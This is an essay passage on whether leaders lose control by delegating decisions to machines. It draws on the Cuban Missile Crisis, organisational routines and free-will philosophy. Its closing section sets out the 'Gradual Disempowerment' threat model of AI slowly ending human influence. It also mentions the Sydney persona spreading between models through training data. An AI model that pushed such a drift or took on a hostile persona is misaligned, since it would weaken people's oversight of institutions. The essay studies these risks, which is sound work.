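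Neither man had software to advise him, but both depended on armies, navies and spy agencies that worked by set procedures. The crisis is therefore a good test of the claim that leaders lose nothing by handing decisions to machines, because their organisations have already programmed those decisions. (Whether earlier causes also fix what people choose is a separate matter.)

### Programmed decisions

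The word "programmed" came into the study of management from computing. In *The new science of management decision*, Simon (1960) called a decision programmed if an organisation has a settled procedure for it, and nonprogrammed if it is new enough that somebody has to think it through. He saw these as two ends of a scale. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Programmed and Nonprogrammed Decisions* explains that managers need the distinction because they have limited time and should save their attention for novel problems.

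The political scientist Graham Allison applied similar ideas to governments in his 1971 book on the crisis, *Essence of Decision*. In one of its three models, a government is a loose collection of organisations, each with a limited set of routines. When something happens, each organisation uses whichever of its routines fits best. The leader is like a quarterback, who can call any play the team has practised but can't invent one on the field. Allison concluded that the best predictor of what a government will do tomorrow is what it is doing today.

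Pearl Harbor shows what he meant. Before the Japanese attack in 1941, the American army commander in Hawaii had three alert programmes to choose from, and he picked the one against sabotage. The routine then determined most of what that choice meant in practice. His men parked their planes close together, where they were easier to guard, and locked up the anti-aircraft ammunition. Both steps made an air attack more damaging.

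### Five routines in October 1962

Khrushchev and his colleagues chose to send the missiles and keep them secret until they were ready. A specially created planning unit handled the voyage. The missiles crossed the Atlantic below deck in ships built to carry timber, and the Americans didn't detect them on the way.

Then the missile regiments took over and built the sites as they always had. Each medium-range site had four launchers, and the sites were about five miles apart, as in the Soviet Union. Each site also had one spare missile for every two launchers, although the Americans would almost certainly have destroyed the launchers before anyone could reload them. American analysts recognised the pattern from photographs of the Soviet Union, and they had a Soviet construction manual from a colonel who was spying for the West. The regiments didn't camouflage the sites during construction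 because they had never done so before.

Khrushchev didn't know how exposed the missiles were. A colleague had assured him that Cuba's forests would hide them. Khrushchev had also made sure that anti-aircraft missiles were sent first, to deal with spy planes, but the crews' standing orders seem to have allowed them to fire only if attacked. The crews watched the U-2 fly over on 14 October and did nothing. The Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, soon suspected that the Americans had found the missiles, but there is no sign that Moscow worried about this until 22 October.

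Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured bombing the missiles. As Krasner (1972) recounts in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, the Air Force had no plan for a small, precise attack. It had a plan for bombing many targets before an invasion, so it talked about some 500 sorties (individual flights) when there were only about 40 known missile sites. It had also classified the missiles as mobile, which meant they could be moved just before an attack, so its commander wouldn't guarantee that a small strike would destroy them all. Civilian experts later found that the missiles were not really mobile, but by then Kennedy had decided on a blockade.

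Much more importantly, he also did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Until 22 October, Pliyev could have used some of them as a last resort if he lost contact with Moscow. The coastal missiles among them had nuclear warheads because that was standard Soviet practice, and there is no evidence that any senior leader considered whether it made sense in Cuba. American planners assumed that nobody would use such weapons there.

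Kennedy supervised the blockade closely. He let the first Soviet ship through, and he ordered the Navy to move its line in from 800 miles to 500, which would give Khrushchev more time to decide. Allison suggested that the Navy didn't comply. This is weak evidence that Navy routine overrode the president's order, because moving many ships across an ocean takes time, and a delay may look like disobedience.

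The hunt for submarines is a better example. The Navy had a procedure for forcing unidentified submarines to the surface, and according to Krasner it used the blockade to test its methods. Recordings of Kennedy's meetings show that his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, described the procedure to him on 24 October, so Kennedy knew roughly what the Navy would do. But nobody in Washington knew that each of the four Soviet submarines in the area carried a nuclear torpedo.

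On 27 October, an American U-2 pilot on a routine flight to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests got lost near the North Pole and strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect him. The American fighters carried nuclear missiles because Kennedy had raised the alert level five days earlier, and the alert included arming them. He did not know about the flight, which nobody had thought to cancel. Khrushchev complained the next day that his side could easily have mistaken the plane for a bomber.

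The United States had 15 nuclear missiles, called Jupiters, in Turkey. Kennedy feared that if he attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union would attack them and local officers would fire back. On 21 October he ordered a special instruction not to fire without his direct approval. The next morning he learned that the military chiefs hadn't sent it, because they thought it undermined their standing instructions. An official then mentioned that an attack would require "immediate execution of EDP". When Kennedy asked what that was, the official said it was the European Defense Plan, "which is nuclear war".

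The instruction went out about an hour later but covered only the Jupiters. American aircraft in Turkey also carried nuclear bombs and were ready to take off within 15 minutes, under different standing orders. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the aircraft, so Kennedy never heard about this second routine, which carried the same danger.

### What the leaders decided for themselves

None of these routines determined Kennedy's goal. His advisers listed six options: do nothing, apply diplomatic pressure, approach the Cuban leader Fidel Castro secretly, invade, bomb the missiles, or blockade the island. Kennedy ruled out the first two at the start because they didn't interest him, and Krasner argues that this was the most important decision of the crisis. Another president might have accepted the missiles, which Kennedy knew did not dramatically change the balance of power.

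Kennedy also created the group that advised him. It bypassed the usual channels and included his brother Robert, the attorney general, whose job did not cover military policy. Over several days of argument, the president moved from favouring an air strike to choosing a blockade, which suggests that he did more than approve what his organisations had prepared.

On 27 October, a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had already decided to respond to such a shootdown by bombing an anti-aircraft base. That was a programmed decision in Simon's sense, and Kennedy overrode it. Officers in Cuba had ordered the shot without asking Moscow, so retaliation would have punished the Soviet government for a decision it hadn't made.

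That evening, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove the Jupiters from Turkey within a few months, as long as the Soviet side kept this secret. In public, the president promised only not to invade Cuba. No standing plan called for this deal, and the president hid it from NATO and from most of his own government. Khrushchev gave up a project that his armed forces had spent months carrying out. That reversal is hard to explain if policy always changes little from one day to the next.

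### The case against Allison's model

Krasner thinks the model is wrong about how leaders choose and bad for democracy. Presidents appoint the heads of departments, decide whose advice to hear, and can give a task to a different agency. Routines decide only where a president isn't paying attention, and his values determine what he attends to. If voters come to believe that the machinery of government decides everything, they have no reason to punish anyone for a bad decision. Krasner wrote during the Vietnam War, which some former officials were blaming on the "machine". The ministers who defended Robodebt could have made the same excuse.

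He also reinterprets Allison's own evidence. Allison emphasised the ten-day delay between 4 October, when officials approved a flight over western Cuba, and 14 October, when a flight found the missiles. He blamed a quarrel between the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Air Force over who would fly the plane. But a U-2 set out on 9 October and turned back with engine trouble, and then the weather was bad, so the quarrel explains only five of the ten days. Officials had restricted flights earlier for the sensible reason that losing a plane could have embarrassed the president and forced him to stop the flights altogether.

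Krasner doubts that a more optimistic Air Force estimate of the air strike would have changed the outcome. Robert Kennedy disliked the idea of a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor, and the president had learned to distrust military estimates after the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. A blockade also left open the option of an air strike later.

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, object to the logic of the model. Allison assumed that simple rules produce simple, predictable behaviour, and they show that this doesn't follow. One of their examples starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with

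3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

If *x* starts at 0.4, the rule gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913 and so on, never settling down. If *x* starts at 0.41 instead, the tenth result is 0.83 rather than 0.53. Even someone who knows the rule will soon be badly wrong about the result if they are slightly wrong about the starting point. A government has thousands of rules, many of which conflict, so an observer may know that officials will follow a rule without knowing which one.

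They also think Allison undervalued routines. He compared real organisations with a perfectly rational person, which made them look clumsy, whereas Simon compared them with an ordinary person working alone, who can handle very little. In the Polaris missile programme, for example, the US Navy had several teams develop the same vital part independently. If each of three teams has a 50% chance of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, so the organisation is more reliable than any of its teams.

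Kennedy could deliberate for six days only because intelligence routines had found the missiles before Khrushchev was ready to reveal them. In September 1962, American officials received more than 800 reports from Cuban refugees, many of them wrong. Their filing procedure helped them spot two that matched, both describing a convoy that seemed to be towing missiles towards the same area. After the missiles were discovered, six flights in one day produced about 28,000 feet of film, which analysts went through in about another day.

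Other critics doubt that anyone can test the model. According to lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, any outcome, however foolish it looks, could be the choice of a rational person with unusual goals or beliefs. Because the sites were not camouflaged, some analysts suggested that the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to find them. The later rush to hide the sites makes this unlikely, but it took evidence about the Soviet army, not the model alone, to rule it out. Hoyt (2000) also lists David Welch's 1992 review of two decades of work with Allison's models among the high-profile critiques.

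Allison later softened his claim. He first wrote that leaders could disturb their organisations but "not substantially control" them. In the 1999 edition, he and the historian Philip Zelikow wrote that leaders "rarely precisely control" them, as quoted in Defense.info's *Crisis Management and Decision-Making*. The later claim is much easier to defend, but the historian Barton Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition still doesn't explain the crisis or fix some of the first edition's conceptual problems.

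The softer claim fits the evidence well. Routines had little to do with the goals Kennedy set or the deal he made. They had some influence on the options he saw, and much more on what he knew and what his forces did after he gave an order. Krasner himself finds Allison more convincing about how governments carry out decisions than about how they make them. Kennedy gave the crisis nearly all his time and still couldn't keep track of every dangerous routine, and Krasner concludes that the risk of war was even greater than Kennedy realised.

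So the claim that leaders' decisions are already programmed is wrong about the most important choices in 1962. It is also a poor argument for adding software, because the leaders had the least control over the parts of the crisis that were programmed.

### How a routine differs from software

Replacing an organisation's routine with software can change how much control leaders have, even where the routine had already fixed the decision. Bendor and Hammond note that many organisational rules have the same "if this, then that" form as computer programs, but with much vaguer conditions. A person therefore has to judge whether a rule applies, which causes mistakes and delay but also gives them a chance to notice that the rule doesn't suit the situation.

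The most obvious difference between software and the routines of 1962 is speed. Ships needed days to reach the blockade line, and Kennedy used the time to let Khrushchev reconsider. Software can carry out an instruction almost immediately, which helps if the instruction is right. If Kennedy's order to raise the alert had set off every linked step within a second, he would have had no chance to ask what "EDP" meant.

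The comparison is less one-sided on visibility. A programmer can search ordinary code for every rule that ends in a launch. If the military's routines had been written as code, that search would have found the aircraft in Turkey as well as the Jupiters, whereas Kennedy had to rely on somebody in the room remembering them. This advantage is smaller with a language model, because it has no list of rules to search, and a leader still has to know what to ask for.

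People can also refuse. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, remembered how mobilisation had helped to start the First World War and refused to agree to a NATO alert. By one officer's account, the captain of a Soviet submarine harassed by American ships wanted to ready his nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. But refusal isn't always wise or even cautious. The American chiefs held back an order from Kennedy that was meant to prevent a nuclear launch. Ordinary software would have sent that order at once, but it would also have sent a disastrous one.

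Finally, software should be easier to change than military routines. To alter what thousands of soldiers do, a government has to rewrite manuals and retrain people, and most leaders leave office before they finish. An engineer can update every copy of a program in an afternoon, though it may take much longer if the vendor controls the code or, as with Robodebt, ministers don't want to change it. A mistake in an update also reaches every copy, whereas a badly trained regiment affects only one part of an army.

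Some simple machines strengthen a leader's control. The American nuclear weapons in Turkey had no coded locks in 1962, so only orders and discipline stopped a crew from using a weapon. The squadron's commander later recalled that he wouldn't have trusted some of the men with a .22 rifle. The United States later made coded locks routine. They make a weapon much harder to use without the code, but play no part in judging whether an attack is real or recommending a response.

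## If human choices are determined too, what is there to lose?

Routines explain only part of what the leaders did in 1962. A more sweeping argument is that earlier causes fix everything people do, including the choices that look most free, such as Kennedy's secret deal over the missiles in Turkey. A leader would then already be a kind of machine, so replacing her with another one would cost nothing. The argument runs:

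1. A machine's program and inputs fix what it decides.
2. A leader's genes, upbringing and circumstances fix what she decides.
3. Nobody controls a choice that earlier causes have fixed.
4. So the leader never controlled her decisions in the first place.
5. So she loses no control by handing them to a machine.

Step 2 assumes determinism. People who make this argument often leave step 3 unstated, though most of the philosophical dispute is about it.

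### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, thought people were too relaxed about automation. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change it. His best counterexample was a type of checkers program that compared the games it had won and lost, then adjusted how much weight it gave to things like captured pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer.

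Wiener worried that machines could act faster than people could correct them. If software makes one decision a second and an official needs an hour to notice a problem, the software will have made 3,600 decisions before she can intervene. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles can't stand up because he doesn't feel where his limbs are. Similarly, an off switch doesn't help an official who doesn't know she should press it.

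He also worried that people would give machines the wrong purpose. An owner who tells his automated bottle factory to produce as much as possible might go bankrupt making bottles nobody wants before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points but destroy the country it was defending.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a checkers program of this kind, replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes his claim that a machine "does not possess a will", and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who disagrees, he wrote, must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new.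 Meet the original alarmist* quotes a version in which he contradicts Wiener by name.

Samuel seems to have thought that no sensible reader would accept that people are mechanical, but steps 1 and 2 come close to implying that they are. In any case, his reply doesn't address either of Wiener's dangers, because neither requires the machine to have a will. The bottle factory, for example, does exactly what its owner asked. In later comments on Wiener's *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel accepted that computers were taking over many tasks once thought to need people, but he still called Wiener's concern with the dangers an "obsession".

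### What determinism would and wouldn't mean

If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, but people could still be unpredictable. In Bendor and Hammond's example, a simple rule fixes a series of numbers that is still very hard to forecast. A good forecast doesn't prove determinism either, since a program might predict interest-rate decisions correctly only because the committee is consistent.

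Determinism doesn't make deliberation pointless either. If it is true, the past ensured that Kennedy would argue with his advisers for six days, but the debate still helped cause the blockade of Cuba. Without that debate, he might well have bombed the island instead.

Physicists haven't settled whether determinism is true, though the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics casts doubt on it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018). The philosopher Ted Honderich thinks that ordinary choices and brain chemistry probably follow causal laws even if single particles don't.

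Randomness wouldn't obviously give people more control over their choices. Suppose Kennedy's reasons for a blockade and for an air strike had been exactly balanced, and a random event in his brain had made him choose the blockade. It is hard to see how this would have given him more control than a determined choice.

Philosophers therefore divide into three main camps. Compatibilists think people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Libertarians (the name is unrelated to politics here) think that freedom requires choices the past doesn't fix, and that people make such choices. Sceptics think people lack the freedom needed to deserve blame, and many think this would be so even if determinism were false.

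### Could the leader have done otherwise?

One reason to accept step 3 is that a leader whose choices are determined apparently could not have chosen differently, because that would have required changing the distant past or the laws of nature. *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* (2009) sets out the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. If that principle is true, the leader may not be responsible for her choices.

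In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Harry Frankfurt (1969) argued that the principle is false, using a story. Jones is deciding whether to shoot Smith. Unknown to Jones, Black wants Smith dead and has arranged to take control of Jones if he is about to back out. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Because of Black, Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

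Some philosophers reply that Black needs a reliable sign of what Jones is about to do. If the sign is reliable because determinism is true, the story assumes that determined people can be responsible, which is the point in dispute. If it isn't fully reliable, Jones could still have done otherwise. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism but argues that Frankfurt's stories shouldn't change the mind of anyone who began with the common-sense principle.

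Derk Pereboom is a sceptic about free will, but he still thinks Frankfurt was right. Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* describes a story Pereboom uses to try to avoid the problem with the sign. Joe is tempted to cheat on his taxes and could refrain only if he first paid serious attention to the moral reasons against it. A hidden device will make him cheat if he does pay attention, but he never does, and he cheats on his own. His inattention at any moment doesn't determine that he will cheat, because he could still start paying attention a moment later. But he knew of nothing he could have done that would have freed him from blame.

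Even if Frankfurt is right, a government shouldn't be reassured. Suppose a minister approves a benefit cut for her own reasons, not knowing that the software would have issued it even if she had refused. She is responsible for approving it, but her government has lost the power to stop it, so it no longer controls benefits in Chin and colleagues' sense.

### Guidance control

If responsibility doesn't require the power to do otherwise, it must require something else, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call guidance control. In a car with dual controls, a learner who turns right has guidance control of the turn, even if the instructor would have forced the car right had the learner tried to go left. As a first approximation, *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (Fischer and Ravizza 1998) defines guidance control as acting from one's own reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism here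 is a way of reaching decisions, such as ordinary deliberation.

We test whether a mechanism is reasons-responsive by asking what it would have done if the reasons had been different. Suppose the mayor of the flooded town sends the buses to the hospital first, but she might have learned any of ten other facts, each a good reason to send them to the school instead. If she would have recognised eight of them as good reasons and acted on five, her way of deciding responds to reasons fairly well, but it doesn't if she would have sent the buses to the hospital whatever anyone told her. She can pass this test even if her choices are determined, because it concerns what she would have done in different circumstances.

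In their fuller account, Fischer and Ravizza require a person to recognise reasons in a regular, understandable pattern and to act on them in at least some cases. If they required her to act on them every time, weak-willed people could never be to blame. The mechanism that produces her action must also be her own, which means she has come to see herself as someone whose choices affect the world and as a fair target for praise and blame.

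Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this theory for the tracking condition in their account of meaningful human control. Software can respond to reasons to some extent, so a compatibilist can't assume that only people do. The ownership condition is harder for a machine to meet, because it is unclear what it would mean for software to accept blame.

### The four cases of Professor Plum

Pereboom has the best-known argument that none of this is enough. In each of four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, summarises the 2001 version:

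1. Neuroscientists created Plum and use a radio-like device to produce each of his mental states, moment by moment, including the reasoning that leads him to kill White.
2. The neuroscientists can't steer him, but they programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. Later, in the circumstances he meets, this leads him to kill her.
3. Plum is an ordinary man. His home and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to prevent it.
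4. Plum had a normal upbringing. Determinism is true, and the past and the laws of nature lead him to reason in the same way and kill her.

In every case, Plum meets the leading compatibilist conditions for responsibility. He can resist his desire to kill, but he endorses it. The desire fits his character, and he would have held back if some of his reasons had been different. Pereboom expects most people to agree that Plum isn't responsible when scientists steer him. By "responsible" he means deserving blame just for knowingly doing wrong, whether or not the blame does any good. Philosophers call this basic desert.

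Pereboom then asks what could make Plum responsible later in the series. Moving the interference back to the start of Plum's life only adds a delay. Replacing the scientists with parents and neighbours makes the causes more familiar, and replacing those with ordinary determinism removes anyone who set out to shape him. Pereboom thinks none of these changes could make Plum deserve blame if he didn't already. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in any of the cases, because factors beyond his control always cause his decision.

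Some critics objected that a man steered moment by moment isn't acting at all. Matheson thinks Pereboom weakened his argument unnecessarily when he revised it in response (*In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, 2015). In the newer version, the scientists make Plum's reasoning more selfish by pressing a button once, just before he starts to think.

Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, adds made-up numbers. Making Plum kill White takes 15 units of extra selfishness, and the scientists give him exactly 15. If he had just received an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16, so he would have spared her. Plum's reasoning therefore responds to circumstances, as Fischer and Ravizza require. But there was no pay rise, and the scientists knew that 15 would be enough.

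### Should we accept the parallel?

McKenna, a compatibilist, accepts that the four cases are alike but starts from the other end, with the ordinary Plum, who can feel remorse, pride and gratitude and grew up like anyone else. People who haven't made up their minds about determinism can't say at the outset that this man is not responsible. If the cases are alike, they should be just as unsure about the Plum whom scientists steer. McKenna concludes only that this Plum may be responsible.

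Pereboom replies that people with open minds should let the strange cases influence them. McKenna concedes that they should have some influence, but he points to real lives that support the opposite conclusion. His example is Ann, who as a child watched a parent go through brutal early chemotherapy and came to believe that nobody should waste their life. She didn't choose the experience that gave her this value, yet most people would regard it as her own and hold her responsible for acting on it. Pereboom admits that cases like Ann's count against his view, and that someone who doesn't share his intuitions isn't irrational. The four-case argument may make scepticism more plausible, but it doesn't prove step 3.

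Other philosophers think the cases differ because it matters how a person came to have her values. In an example by Alfred Mele, a dean wants an easygoing professor to publish more, so he has her secretly brainwashed into sharing the values of her hardest-working colleague. The next day the two women want the same things and work equally hard, but only the colleague developed her values herself. Fischer similarly argues that Plum isn't responsible when scientists interfere just before he decides, but could be if they only designed him at the start of his life. Buckareff goes further in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* and argues that what Plum does under direct manipulation isn't his own intentional action.

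Pereboom answers that small outside influences affect people all the time. A bad smell can make people judge others more harshly, and bad news can make them behave worse, but we still think they act from their own deliberation. It is hard to explain why a button that has a similar effect on Plum should be different. McKenna adds that a sceptic can always rewrite the story to give Plum whatever history a compatibilist asks for.

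Even if human choices are determined, how a leader reached a decision still matters when judging an adviser's influence. Suppose two ministers both support a road charge. One has read the studies and argued with her officials. The other has an adviser that secretly left out every opposing study that might have persuaded her. Both would sign the same paper, but the second could change her mind if she were told what her adviser had done.

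### Being caused is not the same as being controlled

Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, argued in *Elbow Room* (1984) that the past doesn't control anybody. To control something, you must be able to get it into whichever of its possible states you want. A girl flying a radio-controlled plane watches where it goes and corrects its course. The wind also affects the plane but doesn't control it, because the wind has no destination in mind and doesn't correct anything. Likewise, the past affects what people do, but it has no goal for them and makes no corrections.

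Plum's neuroscientists are more like the girl. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggested that people excuse Plum because they assume that if he had been kinder, the scientists would have made him more selfish to compensate. Pereboom responds by stipulating that the device can't deliver more than 15 units. He also imagines replacing the scientists with a machine that came into existence by chance, and thinks Plum would still deserve no blame.

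That may be right about blame, but the changes remove most of what made the scientists controllers. A machine that nobody designed and that has no aims controls Plum only in the sense that the weather does. A person can therefore be free of control by others and still, if Pereboom is right, not deserve blame for what he does, but Step 3 treats being controlled and not deserving blame as the same thing.

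The psychologist B. F. Skinner applied similar reasoning to whole societies. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), he argued that people's surroundings control their behaviour anyway, so society should design those surroundings deliberately. He had already described such a society in his novel *Walden Two*. The community's founder says the residents can do whatever they want, but they have learned since childhood to want only what they can have. McKenna quotes the philosopher Robert Kane, who calls this "covert nonconstraining control", because the residents never notice anyone forcing them to do anything.

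Noam Chomsky replied in the *New York Review of Books* that Skinner had almost no evidence for his larger claims. Terms like "reinforcement" have a precise meaning in animal experiments, but Chomsky argued that Skinner's claims are either false or empty when he applies these terms to human life in general. He also thought Skinner's theory gave no basis for judging whether a free society or a police state was better. This is a serious problem for the numbered argument too, because even if something always shapes what a leader wants, it matters a great deal whether that influence is her childhood or a company that can retrain her AI adviser next month.

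### Does the brain decide before the person does?

Many people think neuroscience has already settled the question, mainly because of an experiment that Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983. Volunteers watched a dot go round a clock face, flexed a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, and then reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a slow build-up of activity, called the readiness potential, which began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved in spontaneous movements. By the volunteers' reports, the urge came only about 200 milliseconds before. The brain seemed to have started the movement about a third of a second before the volunteers were aware of the urge. Libet thought people could still veto the movement at the last moment.

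Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered another explanation in 2012. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and in their model, a person with no reason to move at a particular time moves when this activity crosses a threshold. Libet lined up many recordings by the moment of movement and averaged them. If each movement followed a threshold crossing, the average would show a rise beforehand even if the person had not yet decided to move when the rise began.

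They tested this by interrupting volunteers with clicks at unpredictable times and telling them to move as quickly as possible after each one. The fastest responses tended to follow moments when brain activity had already drifted in the right direction, as their model predicted. In this model the decision comes much later than Libet thought, but it still has physical causes, so the result doesn't refute determinism.

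Choosing when to flex a finger is also a poor model of governing, because no moment is better than any other. Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) compared arbitrary choices with ones that mattered. About 20 people pressed a button to choose between pairs of charities. In some rounds, their choice could win the chosen charity $1,000. In others, both charities would get $500 either way. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent or much weaker before the ones that mattered.

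The study was small, and a missing signal doesn't mean the choices had no earlier causes in the brain. But it means Libet's finding may not apply to decisions people make for reasons. A leader who spends six days choosing between an air strike and a blockade is making a very different kind of decision from someone choosing when to move a finger.

### Sapolsky and Mitchell

Two scientists published books in 2023 that reach opposite conclusions. In *Determined*, the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky traces an action back through brain activity in the second before it, hormones in the hours before, adolescence, childhood, life in the womb, genes and culture. He finds no point at which free will could act, and challenges his opponents to find a neuron whose behaviour is independent of all this. He wants people to give up blame and praise, though he would still restrain dangerous people, as we keep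 a car with faulty brakes off the road.

The geneticist Kevin Mitchell argues in *Free Agents* that evolution produced creatures that act for their own reasons. He thinks physics leaves more than one future open, and that an animal as a whole helps settle which one happens by acting on what its perceptions and memories mean to it.

Sapolsky's challenge to libertarians is fair, but compatibilists never claimed that neurons act without causes. Mitchell's claim that the future is open goes beyond what physicists have established. His account of how creatures come to act for reasons may be more useful, and a compatibilist could accept most of it even if the future is fixed.

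### Where the numbered argument fails

| View | Step that fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and libertarians | 2 | The past leaves more than one choice open |
| Fischer and Ravizza, Dennett | 3 | A choice can have causes and still be under the chooser's control |
| McKenna | 3 | Nobody has shown that it is true |
| Pereboom, Sapolsky | 5 | Not deserving blame doesn't make all ways of deciding equal |

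The failure at step 5 matters most because it doesn't depend on who is right about free will. Pereboom's case supports step 3 only if "control" means whatever a person needs in order to deserve blame. In step 5, "control" has to mean the ability to set goals and reach them, since that is what a government might lose by using AI. For example, even if nobody in a house has free will, they lose control of the temperature when someone glues the thermostat's dial in place.

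Even if earlier causes determine what everyone does, it matters what decision-makers want and whom they obey. Otherwise, Kennedy would have lost nothing by letting Soviet generals run the American navy. It likewise matters what goals software pursues and whose instructions it follows.

### What a sceptic can still say for human decisions

Someone who thinks nobody ever deserves blame can still have good reasons to care who decides. Pereboom thinks people can deliberate rationally even if their choices are determined. According to Caruso, he requires that they not be certain which option they will choose, and that they believe they would normally act on their judgement of which option is best. Peter van Inwagen's example of a room with two doors shows why the second condition matters. If you know that one door is locked but not which one, you can't sensibly deliberate about which door to leave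 by. A minister whose choices are determined can meet both conditions when her decision has an effect, but she can't meet the second if she knows that the software will issue the order whatever she concludes.

A sceptic can also want someone to correct mistakes in time. That is sometimes a reason to prefer software, which can be easier to change than a stubborn minister's mind. But Wiener's warning still applies if the software acts faster than anyone can review its decisions.

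Holding people to account doesn't require blame in Pereboom's sense either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would still ask a wrongdoer why she did it and whether she thinks it was right, and might then ask her to apologise or change. The purpose is to protect people, repair relationships and improve her character. Bruce Waller, another sceptic, thinks people can take charge of a task without deserving blame if it fails. The tracing condition in meaningful human control could work the same way, with an official who understands the system, takes charge of it and explains what it did.

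Software can serve some of these purposes. A government can retrain a model after a bad recommendation, which protects the next person. It is harder to see what an apology from the model would mean to a family that received a false debt notice. Elections also influence politicians even if their choices are determined, because the prospect of losing office is one of the causes of those choices. That influence isn't always good, as the bail judges facing re-election showed, but voters have no comparable influence over software.

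It also matters whose aims a decision serves. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, describes the critic Lewis Mumford's argument that large technical systems used to be weakened by their dependence on people who sometimes disobeyed. Mumford thought automation made these systems more dangerous by removing that weakness. A sceptic can agree, because a refusal is just as useful if earlier causes fixed it. Vasily Arkhipov's upbringing may have fixed his refusal on the Soviet submarine, but it was still fortunate that he was there.

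People also have different pasts, so they tend to object to different things. Suppose five officials have to carry out an unlawful order, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one will refuse is 67%. If five copies of one model with the same 20% chance of refusing do the job instead, and all respond the same way, the chance is only 20%.

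## Gradual loss of control through many small delegations

If a large government replaced five officials who might refuse an unlawful order with five copies of one AI model, the change would be small and might well save money. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that enough changes like this, each sensible to the people who make it, could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and the state. In their scenario, people hand over one task after another because machines do it better or more cheaply, and institutions that no longer need people gradually stop serving them. This happens without any AI seizing power or needing to plan to.

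The argument depends on why institutions serve people now. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that governments and companies can't function without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, so they have to keep enough of those people alive and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They argue that institutions would probably serve people worse if they no longer needed human cooperation, but they don't claim that institutions serve people well now.

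### The economy, culture and the state

Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Someone who wants coffee can buy it because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and she can usually pay for it because someone wants her work. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

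People could gradually lose control even while getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers earn 60 of it. AI then raises output to 400, but the workers' share falls to 20%, so they earn 80. They have a third more to spend, but their wages now pay for at most a fifth of what the economy produces, down from three fifths. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer afford necessities, for example because companies running AI outbid them for land and energy. If land and energy tripled in price, the workers' 80 would buy less than half as much of them as their 60 did.

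Companies would hand over decisions as well as labour, because a firm that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, leaving fewer able to do the work later. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US census figures showing that AI use among companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August. That is a fast rise, but the figures don't distinguish companies that use AI to draft emails from those that let it choose suppliers.

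The argument about culture uses an idea from the study of evolution. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined every community that adopted it would tend to die out. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to one another could sustain such a belief with few human believers. The best example so far is minor. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts got into the training data of later models, and a few lines of instructions could then make another company's model behave like Sydney. People did most of the spreading, so this is weak evidence that a culture could continue without them.

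Governments that needed taxes and soldiers had reasons to educate their people and give them rights. Governments that rely on oil revenue need taxpayers less and are often less accountable to them, and the same might happen to a government that relied on taxes from AI companies. It would also need fewer police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Politicians would still pass laws, but AI might draft them, explain what existing laws mean and advise politicians on which new ones to pass.

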